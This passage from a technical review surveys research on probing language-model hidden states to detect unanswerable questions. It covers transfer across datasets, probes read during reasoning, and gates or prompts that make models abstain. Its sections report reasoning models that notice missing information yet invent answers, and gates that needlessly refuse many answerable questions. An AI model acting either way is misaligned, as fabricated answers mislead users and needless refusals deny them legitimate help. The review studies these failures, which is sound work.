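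Different grounds for abstaining gave clearly different directions when genre was held constant. The cosine between the directions for ambiguity and invented names was 0.163. That is about eight times the typical value for random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions, but far from 1, the value for identical directions. The comparison is approximate because the two directions come from neighboring layers.

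### Sparse features found on one dataset

If a probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 picks up that dataset's quirks, a direction learned without answerability labels might generalize better. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They used ready-made dictionaries of about 131,000 features for layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2.

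A fitted scale and threshold turned each feature's activity on the last token into a prediction, and 2,000 SQuAD questions were used to find the features that predicted best. Linear probes were trained on the same questions. At layer 31, the probes were right about 90% of the time on new SQuAD questions, and the best single feature was right about 80% of the time. The probes' higher accuracy is expected because each probe has thousands of adjustable weights.

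Heindrich and colleagues then moved both detectors to four other datasets:

| Test set | Answerable example | Unanswerable example | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK, short passages | "Singapore has reported 16 deaths." Where are the deaths? | "Showed the arrest of the prime suspect." Where was the arrest? | A few features match the probe |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | A passage on a TV renewal, with a question about the show's last season | A question paired with a similar example's passage | Features do badly |
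| Equations | n and v given, find n / v | n and u given, find n × t | The probe and several features do well |
| Celebrities | The age of Gerard Butler | The age of an invented person | Some features do well, the probe badly |

The results also varied by layer, with considerably worse detection of unsolvable equations at layer 20. Ten probes, each trained on a different sample of SQuAD questions, pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot.

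When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with over 80% accuracy, but it was not one of the features selected on SQuAD. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Training the features without labels was meant to avoid fitting them to one dataset. Choosing among 131,000 of them by SQuAD score brings that problem back, because the chosen feature may just be the one that best fits SQuAD.

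The signal may carry over better than these failures suggest, because Heindrich and colleagues kept the threshold they had fitted on SQuAD. That threshold may have been wrong for the new questions, just as Lavi and colleagues' threshold was wrong when they applied their SQuAD direction to MuSiQue. Poorly placed thresholds could also explain why ten nearly parallel probes had such different accuracies.

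The celebrity test has a different flaw: it measures whether the model recognizes the name. Its passages never mention anyone's age, so a SQuAD probe trained to detect that a passage lacks the answer should flag the questions about both Gerard Butler and the invented person, and may be working correctly even though it fails the test.

### Transfer between six datasets

Kamiński and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer, on six models from four families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used two datasets for each of three reasons a question can be unanswerable: the question leaves out needed information (SUM and UMWP), the passage does (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), or nobody knows the answer (SelfAware and KUQ). Each dataset supplied 600 questions, or 568 for SUM, half of them answerable. They trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to the others without adjustment. They measured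 performance by AUROC, so a poorly placed threshold could not affect the results.

Probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on scored 0.94 to 0.98, averaged over the four datasets in the main analysis. Probes trained on one maths dataset and tested on the other scored 0.77 to 0.97, and those transferred between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue scored 0.77 to 0.90. Words predict little on any of these four datasets, at least according to the available baselines, so the probes must rely on something else when they transfer.

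Transfer between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for different reasons depended on the layer. For each model, the researchers used the layer with the best average score when probes were tested on the same dataset they were trained on. When that average covered four datasets, probes trained on maths and tested on SQuAD 2.0, or the reverse, scored 0.66 to 0.94. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to the average changed the chosen layer in three models, by one layer in Gemma 4 12B, five in Granite 4.1 8B and nine in Qwen3.5-9B. The lowest score between maths and SQuAD 2.0 then fell to 0.38, and scores between maths and MuSiQue ranged from 0.17 to 0.90.

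An AUROC of 0.17 means that, given one question of each kind, the probe ranks them in the wrong order 83% of the time. Probes at both layers had excellent scores on questions from the dataset they were trained on, so a user could not have told from those scores which layer would fail on other questions.

Kamiński and colleagues got better results by training a probe on maths problems and SelfAware together. It reached 0.94 on SQuAD 2.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.87 for Ministral 3 8B, although its training data included no questions with passages. The researchers chose the layer that worked best on SQuAD, so these scores are upper bounds. Still, at that layer, a probe can learn most of what it needs for questions with passages from the other questions.

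### Do known-unknowns have a direction of their own?

Probes trained on SelfAware performed close to chance on SUM, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.57. Taken at face value, this suggests that models represent questions whose answers nobody knows differently from problems with missing information. Before their first transfer test, Kamiński and colleagues had decided to conclude that a model has separate representations if its average transfer AUROC was 0.65 or less, or was at least 0.20 below the AUROC on the probes' own training dataset. Four of the six models met this rule, two of them only just. All six met it when the layer was chosen using the training dataset alone.

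The word baseline casts doubt on this reading, because the two halves of SelfAware come from different kinds of sources. KUQ was meant as a second check, but it has the same flaw. A classifier that uses only words also scores 0.94 on KUQ, and one trained on either dataset scores 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A SelfAware probe may therefore have learned mostly to recognize genre, which doesn't help on SUM.

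Reliance on genre could even hide a signal that the probe does pick up. The two halves of a SUM pair share a genre, so the genre part of the probe's score varies from pair to pair but hardly at all within a pair. Suppose the unanswerable half always scores slightly higher than its twin, but the differences between pairs are much larger. Every pair is then in the right order, yet with n pairs the AUROC is only

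(n + 1) / 2n

which for the 284 pairs that 568 items would make is 0.502. A comparison within pairs would reveal such a signal, but the published scores pool all the questions.

Removing the part of the hidden state that can be predicted from the words tests this idea. The table gives AUROC for probes trained on SelfAware. The last two columns show whether these probes work better on the other set of known-unknowns than on maths, as they should if known-unknowns had their own direction.

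| Model | To SUM | To SUM, word cues removed | To and from KUQ, word cues removed | To both maths sets, word cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

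Transfer to SUM improved in every model and passed 0.65 in three. In both Gemma models, the SelfAware probe now worked better on SUM's maths questions than on KUQ. In three of the other four models, it scored only about 0.02 higher on KUQ. Only Granite still seems to treat known-unknowns separately.

A signal remains in SelfAware after the word cues are removed. Probes on the cleaned hidden states scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware itself. On the questions that the word classifier got wrong, AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99.

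How well the probes carried over also depended on the layer. KUQ probes scored above 0.65 on SUM in one of six models at one layer and in three at the other. For Qwen3.5-9B, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

Kamiński and colleagues also compared the directions themselves, using differences in class averages. In all six models, the angle between the known-unknowns direction and the plane containing the maths and passage directions was 5 to 16 degrees larger than the angle between those two directions. But angles between hidden-state directions depend on the scale of each coordinate. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart, but dividing the first coordinate of each by 10 puts them at right angles.

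Whitening removes this dependence by rescaling the space so that hidden states vary equally in every direction:

h′ = Σ^(−1/2) h

After whitening with Σ, the covariance matrix of the pooled hidden states, the extra angle was not significantly above zero in any model, and in three it was significantly below zero. Replacing SQuAD 2.0 with MuSiQue reversed the original result for both Gemma models, even without whitening.

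None of these checks proves that the grounds share a representation. Removing word cues may discard part of what makes known-unknowns distinctive, and there is no strong reason to prefer whitened angles to ordinary ones. Kamiński and colleagues leave the question open, which seems right. Settling it would require known-unknowns with closely matched answerable partners, which are hard to write. Making "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" answerable by asking about the past also changes the tense, which a word classifier would detect.

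### Conversations that become answerable

People often explain a task over several messages, so a question can be unanswerable at first and answerable later. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations, each revealing a task one fact at a time. The tasks were solving school maths problems, writing short Python functions and turning data into sentences. A conversation counted as underspecified until the user had supplied every essential fact. The four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters replied after each message, and the researchers read the hidden state just before each reply.

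Probes trained on single questions failed when applied to conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions, their AUROC was 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models. Probes on the first layer or two did better, at 0.77 to 0.85, but the researchers attribute part of that to surface features. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe classified the task as complete too soon, typically by one or two messages.

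One possible reason for scores below chance is that an opening message such as "I made 6 trays of them" contains no question. The probes were trained on unanswerable questions that were fully worded but had some information left out. The model's own replies also interfere, and removing them from the conversation raised Granite's best score from 0.789 to 0.829.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.925 to 0.935, but the share of the conversation that had passed, used alone as a score, reached 0.934, because early messages are nearly always underspecified and late ones nearly always complete. Comparing only states at the same message number removes much of the advantage from position, and the probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81. A bag-of-words classifier on the user's messages scored 0.79.

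The best achievable score here is probably low, and the word-based baseline is already high. In one conversation, a baker makes 6 trays of 12 muffins and sells them at $2 each, which comes to $144. A later message adds that a quarter of the muffins went to charity, so the answer is $108. The conversation is labeled underspecified before that message, but nothing in the earlier text suggests a donation, so even a perfect reader would miss it. With such labels, the probe may match the baseline because both are near the limit of what the text reveals, not because the hidden state contains nothing further.

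The failure of the single-question probes is harder to excuse because they miss a signal that a simple word count detects. Training on isolated questions did not give them a general check for whether enough information is present.

### One direction or several overlapping ones

Lavi and colleagues claim that a single direction captures unanswerability across diverse datasets. Some of the evidence for this holds up against controls for wording. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 when Wagner tested them on CREPE, not far below the 0.69 to 0.73 of probes trained on CREPE. Philosophical vocabulary cannot explain this, since even a word classifier trained on CREPE reached only 0.59. Wording does not explain the transfer of vectors from RepLiQA to SQuAD 2.0 either.

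Good transfer does not require the two datasets to share one direction, however. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves, hidden states vary equally in every direction, and a dataset's own best direction has an AUROC of 0.95. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a borrowed direction at cosine c to the best one scores

AUROC = Φ(1.645 × c)

A cosine of 0.45 is enough for a transfer score of 0.77, and a cosine of 0.78 is enough for 0.90. On these assumptions, the transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue is about what would be expected from two directions that overlap by half to three quarters, even though both datasets concern passages that lack the answer. The overlap would often be smaller between questions that are unanswerable for different reasons, and it would be negative at some layers.

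The fixed vectors of Lavi and colleagues lose less performance than trained classifiers when moved between passage datasets, but this is little evidence of how well they would work on known-unknowns or unfinished conversations. The evidence fits a family of related directions better than a single one. A detector built from one kind of unanswerable question will usually catch some questions of another kind. How many it catches depends on the model and the layer, and measuring that number requires labeled examples of the new kind.

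## How the signal behaves while a model reasons

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. The hidden state of the last prompt token reflects only the question, but the hidden states of the reasoning tokens can also reflect what the model has written so far. A probe on these later states may detect missing information that the model noticed only by trying to solve the problem. It may also simply detect that the model has just written "there isn't enough information".

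In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Yi Liu, Xiangyu Liu and colleagues studied the replies and hidden states of reasoning models. They conclude that the models recognize unanswerable maths problems but often fail to abstain.

### Invented answers and endless loops

The researchers gave five models 1,000 unanswerable problems from SUM. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided and, if that was not enough, to reply "I don't know" and give a reason. Each reply could be up to 10,000 tokens long.

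| Model | Abstained correctly | Invented an answer | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% |

One problem asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)]. The original version defined a ⊗ b as a²/b, which makes the answer −2/3, but the edited version describes ⊗ only as combining two nonzero numbers. One reply assumed that ⊗ meant addition and answered 0. Another repeatedly returned to the same sentence, suggested that the problem might lack information, and then kept guessing what ⊗ could mean.

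Running out of tokens was the more common failure for every model. Some of these replies might have ended in abstention with a larger budget, so the last column doesn't show that the models would never have stopped.

### Interrupting the reasoning

To test whether the models had detected the flaw in a problem before failing, the researchers interrupted their replies and asked for an immediate answer. They interrupted the looping replies at each "wait" and the replies with invented answers at each paragraph break. At one or more of these points, the models correctly answered "I don't know" for 53% to 85% of the problems that had ended in loops and 19% to 47% of those that had ended in invented answers.

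A long reasoning chain has many stopping points, so an occasional "I don't know" could occur by chance. On average, 6% to 37% of the stopping points in failed replies produced "I don't know", compared with 70% to 87% in replies that correctly abstained.

In a later experiment that serves as a partial control, the researchers cut the reasoning short as soon as the model answered "I don't know" at a stopping point. This lowered accuracy on SUM's answerable problems by only 0.7 to 6 points, so the interruptions seldom replaced correct answers. They may have replaced wrong answers more often, which would not change accuracy.

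At each stopping point, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models gave a correct explanation for 81% to 99% of the failed problems. But the request stated that the problem was unanswerable, and finding a flaw after learning that one exists is much easier than noticing it unprompted.

### Reading the hidden state along the way

The probe in this study reads the output of the attention heads at one layer, before the model adds it to the residual stream. If xᵢ is that output for token i of the reasoning, the score after t tokens is

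score(t) = (1/t) Σ sigmoid(θ·xᵢ), summed over i = 1 to t

The researchers trained the weights θ on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems, using 1,000 randomly chosen tokens from each chain of reasoning. They classified a problem as unanswerable if the score exceeded 0.5. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning progressed and ended above 0.8 for most of the models.

The rise in accuracy does not necessarily show that the models got better at recognizing the flaw. Averaging over more tokens reduces noise, so accuracy would increase even if every token carried the same weak signal. Later tokens also follow more of the model's output, which may already mention that information is missing.

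Over the whole reasoning chain, the probe's AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM's test problems and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP, although the researchers had trained the probe only on SUM.

The probe also works on SUM problems where the model fails to abstain. The lower-bound calculation used for Du and Hu's detector gives an AUROC on these problems of at least 0.89 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and at least 0.85 for each of the other four models.

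### How much of the signal comes before the reasoning

Kamiński and colleagues read the same 7-billion-parameter model at the last prompt token, before it had written anything.

| Where the probe reads R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AUROC on SUM | AUROC on UMWP |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.948 |
| Average over the whole chain of reasoning | 0.912 | 0.926 |

Much of the signal is therefore present before the model starts to reason. On UMWP, the probe applied before reasoning even scores higher than the one applied to the reasoning, probably because Kamiński and colleagues trained it on UMWP. On SUM, the probe on the reasoning had an advantage because it was trained on about nine times as many problems. The comparison can't show how much the reasoning adds, if anything. Measuring that would require training both probes on the same problems.

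The accuracy of "above 0.8" is not directly comparable with these AUROCs, because accuracy depends on a threshold. A rough conversion is possible if the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width and the classes are the same size. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the best possible accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

An AUROC of 0.871 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.79, and an AUROC of 0.912 to about 0.83. Comparing the prompt's AUROC of 0.871 with an accuracy of 0.83 would wrongly suggest that the prompt was the better place to read the signal.

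*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) raises a related concern about probes that predict whether a chain of reasoning will reach the right answer. Most studies of these probes don't control for problem difficulty, which hidden states also encode, so a probe that appears to track the reasoning may mostly be detecting how hard the problem is. Similarly, a probe for unanswerability could score well throughout the reasoning by detecting information the model had already encoded from the prompt.

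### Stopping the model when the signal appears

The remedy in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* runs the probe at the end of each segment of reasoning, for example when the model writes "wait". If the score passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction and closes the reasoning. The instruction warns that the problem may lack information, forbids unstated assumptions and tells the model to output "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. The model then writes the final response itself, so it can still answer the question if the probe was wrong.

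The table shows the results on SUM's 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable test problems.

| Model | Abstains, before | Abstains, after | Answers correctly, before | Answers correctly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
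| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points. On UMWP, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points and accuracy fell by less than 2. The remedy also reduced computation, as the Llama model's average reply to SUM's unanswerable problems fell from 5,088 tokens to 2,419.

Most of the effect comes from the instruction. For the Llama model, the instruction alone raised abstention to 43.3%. When the reasoning was closed without the instruction, abstention reached only 26.1% and invented answers increased. Two existing methods stop reasoning early, one when the model gives the same intermediate answer three times in a row and the other when the model is confident in its answer. Both reduced the Llama model's loops on SUM, but each raised its invented answers by 10.6 points.

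The probe helps decide when to intervene. When the same intervention was triggered by the model answering "I don't know" at a stopping point, instead of by the probe, abstention on SUM was 32 points lower for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 4 to 8 points lower for the other models. On UMWP, however, Qwen3-8B abstained more often with this simpler trigger (91.3% versus 87.3%), but scored about 4 points lower on answerable problems. The study has no condition that gives the instruction on every problem, so it is hard to say how much the probe contributes beyond a well-timed warning.

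A later test found that the probe had no benefit over a good prompt. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reran the remedy on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with questions from several domains. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop as soon as it noticed a gap. The model abstained correctly 79.4% of the time with this prompt alone and 79.2% with the probe added. With the probe, it also declined 33.3% of the answerable questions. The paper does not report how often it did so with the prompt alone, so the probe may not have caused all of these refusals.

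### Watching the words instead

After a model has written several hundred tokens, its text may reveal as much as its hidden state. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, built a detector from 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, it divides the number of these phrases so far by the number of tokens and stops the model if the result exceeds a threshold τ.

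The threshold requires only answerable problems. For each of n such problems, the researchers record M, the highest value that the detector reaches during the reasoning. They then set τ to the k-th smallest M, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

If a new answerable problem comes from the same source as the others, its highest value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance of stopping it by mistake is therefore at most α. The guarantee doesn't extend to problems from a different source, so Xie and colleagues tested the rule on several.

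They compared it with the probe from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, and set both thresholds on GSM8K's school word problems. They also tried partial least squares with one component, which finds the direction with the highest covariance with the label. With two classes, this direction is the difference between the class means, apart from any rescaling of the coordinates. Each cell shows the share of unanswerable problems stopped, then the share of answerable ones stopped by mistake. MiP is a small set of problems with missing premises, and the MMLU questions cover school and college maths.

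| Model | Test set | Probe | Partial least squares | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | UMWP | 56% / 4% | 52% / 6% | 43% / 3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MiP | 88% / 31% | 85% / 8% | 79% / 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MMLU | 98% / 31% | 87% / 2% | 76% / 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | UMWP | 68% / 3% | 90% / 14% | 69% / 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | MiP | 94% / 40% | 98% / 19% | 83% / 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 95% / 41% | 95% / 13% | 86% / 6% |

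On MiP and MMLU, the probe wrongly stopped 31% to 41% of the answerable problems. These problems produce longer chains of reasoning than GSM8K does, so the score has more chances to cross the threshold. Length can't fully explain these errors, because the simpler direction made far fewer on the same chains. As with prompts, a direction close to the difference in means generalized better to new datasets than a fully trained classifier, except on UMWP.

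The phrase counter had an error rate of 7% or less on these sets and needs no access to hidden states. It can't stop a model whose reasoning contains no phrases expressing doubt, and it misses many UMWP problems because the model often finishes before the first check at 250 tokens. After stopping the model, the system still has to decide whether to abstain and what to tell the user.

### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

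Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, using 20 datasets that cover false premises, missing information and unknown answers.

The type of reward is a likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of training. Abstention generally improved while the models learned from example replies and human preferences, then fell when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could verify. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining never earns a reward. Shi and colleagues found that this kind of reinforcement learning could cut refusal rates by more than 80%, and that making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely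 restored them.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same pattern in six newer pairs of models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning versions were worse. The reasoning versions usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on.

Letting an already trained model reason for longer has less consistent effects. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off, which keeps the weights the same. Without retrieved documents, reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average, but 54.6% of the lost abstentions became denials of the question's premise rather than attempts to answer. With retrieved documents, reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount in the other seven models.

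Results in specific fields are just as mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 abstained less on impossible or ambiguous robot tasks when it used more reasoning effort. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases. The model made a diagnosis despite insufficient information 24.2% of the time without reasoning, 18.9% with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens and 23.2% with a budget of 2,048.

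Training can also make reasoning models more likely to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained two models to write a verdict on whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if the verdict was negative. Abstention on questions with missing information rose from 18.6% to 88.5% in one model and from 21.1% to 72.4% in the other, but accuracy on complete questions fell by 4 to 5 points.

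### Do the models err knowingly?

A model errs knowingly only if it recognizes that a problem has no answer and gives one anyway. A probe's success is weak evidence of this, because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the reply.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with ordinary maths errors. In one model, a probe on the first step of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the text. Yet steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and asking the model to revise the answers that the probe flagged didn't help. A signal that can be read therefore can't necessarily be used to correct the model, though these interventions were crude and their failure doesn't prove that the signal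 plays no part in the reasoning.

The remedy proposed by Yi Liu and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it uses the signal to decide when to insert a written warning but doesn't change the signal inside the model. The model then responds to the warning.

The best evidence for the phrase comes from reasoning that models write without interruption. Gu and colleagues used a language model to check whether two models' reasoning mentioned the missing information. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned it for 45.3% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on only 18.6%. If every abstention followed such a mention, as a manual check of 200 abstentions suggests, the model noted the gap but still answered 26.7% of the questions, or about a third of those on which it failed to abstain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, that fraction is about 40%.

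In most of the failures, the model never mentioned a gap, so on this measure it had not noticed one. Some of the other failures may have been reasonable attempts to help, because a model can note that a quantity is missing, choose a plausible value and continue. When a prompt told the models to check for missing information first, they abstained in 90% to 93% of the cases where they had noticed a gap, up from about 40%. This increase is more consistent with a habit of answering than with an inability to act on what they had noticed.

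## Using the signal to make models abstain

One way to act on the unanswerability signal is a gate, which replaces the model's answer with a refusal, a clarifying question or a new search when the question's score exceeds a threshold. The other is steering, which makes the model itself more likely to abstain.

Gating and steering both lose some correct answers. A gate loses one whenever it fires on an answerable question that the model would have got right, and steering makes the model more likely to abstain on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. An easy alternative to both is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to abstain when it can't answer, like the hint Slobodkin and colleagues used in 2023.

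### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose a detector catches 84% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 16% of answerable ones, which is about what Lavi and colleagues' direction achieved on familiar data. If a service refuses every question the detector flags, and 50 of its 1,000 queries are unanswerable, it will refuse 42 of those and 152 of the 950 answerable ones. Only 22% of its refusals will be justified.

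If π is the share of queries that are unanswerable, r the share of those that the gate catches and f the share of answerable queries that it wrongly refuses, then

share of refusals that are justified = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If half the queries were unanswerable, the same detector would be right in 84% of its refusals. When 5% are unanswerable, it blocks 152 answers to prevent 42 made-up ones, which is worthwhile only if a made-up answer does at least 3.6 times as much harm as a needless refusal. This assumes that the model answers every query and gets all the answerable ones right. If it got half of the answerable ones wrong, the detector would block only 76 correct answers. If the model already declined some of the 50 unanswerable queries, the detector would prevent fewer made-up answers.

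A higher threshold works better when unanswerable queries are rare. The table continues the example, assuming that the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width. An error is either an unanswerable query that the gate lets through or an answerable one that it refuses.

| Threshold | Unanswerable caught, of 50 | Answerable refused, of 950 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 50 |
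| Best for an even split | 42 | 152 | 160 |
| One standard deviation higher | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Fewest errors at 5% | 16 | 6 | 40 |

The threshold that is best for an even split causes over three times as many errors as having no gate. The best threshold for this mix catches only a third of the unanswerable queries.

Most of the tests described here use evenly split data, and some thresholds depend on that split. For instance, the median threshold that Luo and colleagues used would flag 500 of the 1,000 queries. Kamiński and colleagues use evenly split data to convert the probe's score into a probability, and their gate fires at 0.5. If only 5% of queries are unanswerable, the odds that a flagged query is unanswerable shrink by a factor of 19. A stated probability of 0.95 then means an even chance, and a stated probability of 0.5, where the gate fires, means a 5% chance.

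### A gate against a one-line instruction

Kamiński and colleagues tested their gate on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When the gate fired, the system gave a fixed abstention message. Otherwise, it gave the model's ordinary reply. For each kind of question, they used a probe trained only on the other kinds, so the gate was always tested on a kind of question absent from the probe's training data. They compared the gated system with the unaided model and with the same model given a one-line instruction to abstain.

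The table shows the share of 2,368 questions that each system handled correctly, by abstaining if the question was unanswerable and giving the right answer otherwise.

| Model | Unaided | Told to abstain | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.378 | 0.636 | 0.589 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.378 | 0.611 | 0.525 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.427 | 0.663 | 0.609 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.315 | 0.582 | 0.515 |

The gate scores 0.15 to 0.21 higher than the unaided models but 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the instruction. Half of the questions are unanswerable, so a system that refused everything would score 0.5, and the gate exceeds that by only 0.02 to 0.11.

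The gate also makes the models refuse far too many answerable questions. At a threshold of 0.5, the gated Qwen model abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions and 64% of answerable ones. For Granite, the figures were 73% and 59%. In the example with 950 answerable questions, Qwen would needlessly refuse about 611.

The main cause is the threshold. For Qwen and Granite, the two models with a detailed breakdown, the gate refused 94% to 99% of maths questions and no SQuAD 2.0 questions. The probe still ranked questions within a dataset better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

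Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because one cutoff can't suit datasets whose scores lie in different ranges. Kamiński and colleagues tried nine thresholds, and the best results, 0.603 for Qwen and about 0.55 for Granite, were still below those from the instruction. A separate threshold for each kind of question might do better, but choosing it would require examples of that kind, which the instruction doesn't need.

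### Asking for missing information

Refusal is a poor response when the user could supply what is missing. Kamiński and colleagues therefore also used a gate in their conversations where the user reveals a task one fact at a time. When triggered, this gate prompted the model to ask about the most important missing fact. They trained its probe on other conversations from the same collection because probes trained on single questions had failed on these conversations.

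A simulated user answered the questions. Another language model picked the unrevealed fact that best answered each question, and the user sent that fact word for word, so no extra information could leak. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with the task done correctly.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
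| Told to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap of the user's messages before the final answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate given the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Gate firing at random, equally often | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |

The probe gate significantly helped two models, hurt Qwen and made no clear difference to Ministral. The recap, which needs no probe, matched or beat the gate on every model.

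Better detection would not have changed much. A gate that fired exactly when information was missing scored at most 0.08 higher than the probe gate, and for Qwen it still did worse than no gate. This is because answering too early does little harm in these conversations. In the muffin conversation, for example, the probe gate prompted Qwen to ask about tray size and price, then failed to fire when the user had not yet mentioned the donation. Qwen answered too soon, but corrected its answer once the donation came up.

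Timing matters, since asking at random moments lowered success for every model. But a well-timed question helps only if the user can answer it. In 62% to 77% of the gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that could not be answered from any of the hidden facts. When Kamiński and colleagues replaced the simulated user with one who never answered questions, Qwen scored 0.163 lower with the gate than without it, and Granite scored 0.097 lower.

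### Choosing which premises to check

A gate can also choose between two prompts, which suits false-premise questions because they need a correction. Wagner tried this on Reddit questions from CREPE, using 120 with false premises and 120 sound ones per model. One prompt asked for an answer, and the other told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The gate used the second prompt for the 35% of questions that a hidden-state probe rated most suspect.

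| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B, false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B, sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B, false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B, sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the checking prompt | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Use it on a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Use it where the probe fires | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The instruction alone works badly here. Qwen challenged sound questions slightly more often than false-premise ones. The probe separated the two better than the prompt did, but the gated models challenged far fewer false premises than with the instruction alone.

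Wagner claims that the gate triples the precision of the challenges, but the table doesn't support this. On evenly split data, the share of Llama's challenges that went to false-premise questions rose from 56% to 75%. At CREPE's natural rate of about one false premise in four questions, that share would rise from 30% to 50%, so half of the challenges would still go to sound questions. Even when a question does have a false premise, the challenge may correct it wrongly. When Llama used the checking prompt on every question, an automated check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false-premise questions.

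The signal on CREPE is too weak for a strict gate. Wagner also looked for thresholds that would let through at most 15% of false-premise questions, and checked each one on separate data using a statistical upper bound. Four of five models had a threshold that passed this check, but those thresholds let through only 9% to 25% of the questions without false premises.

### Answering and scoring in one pass

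Editing hidden states can also improve a model's answers, but the edits may spoil the signal. Luo and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to improve answers and detect missing information in a single run of the model.

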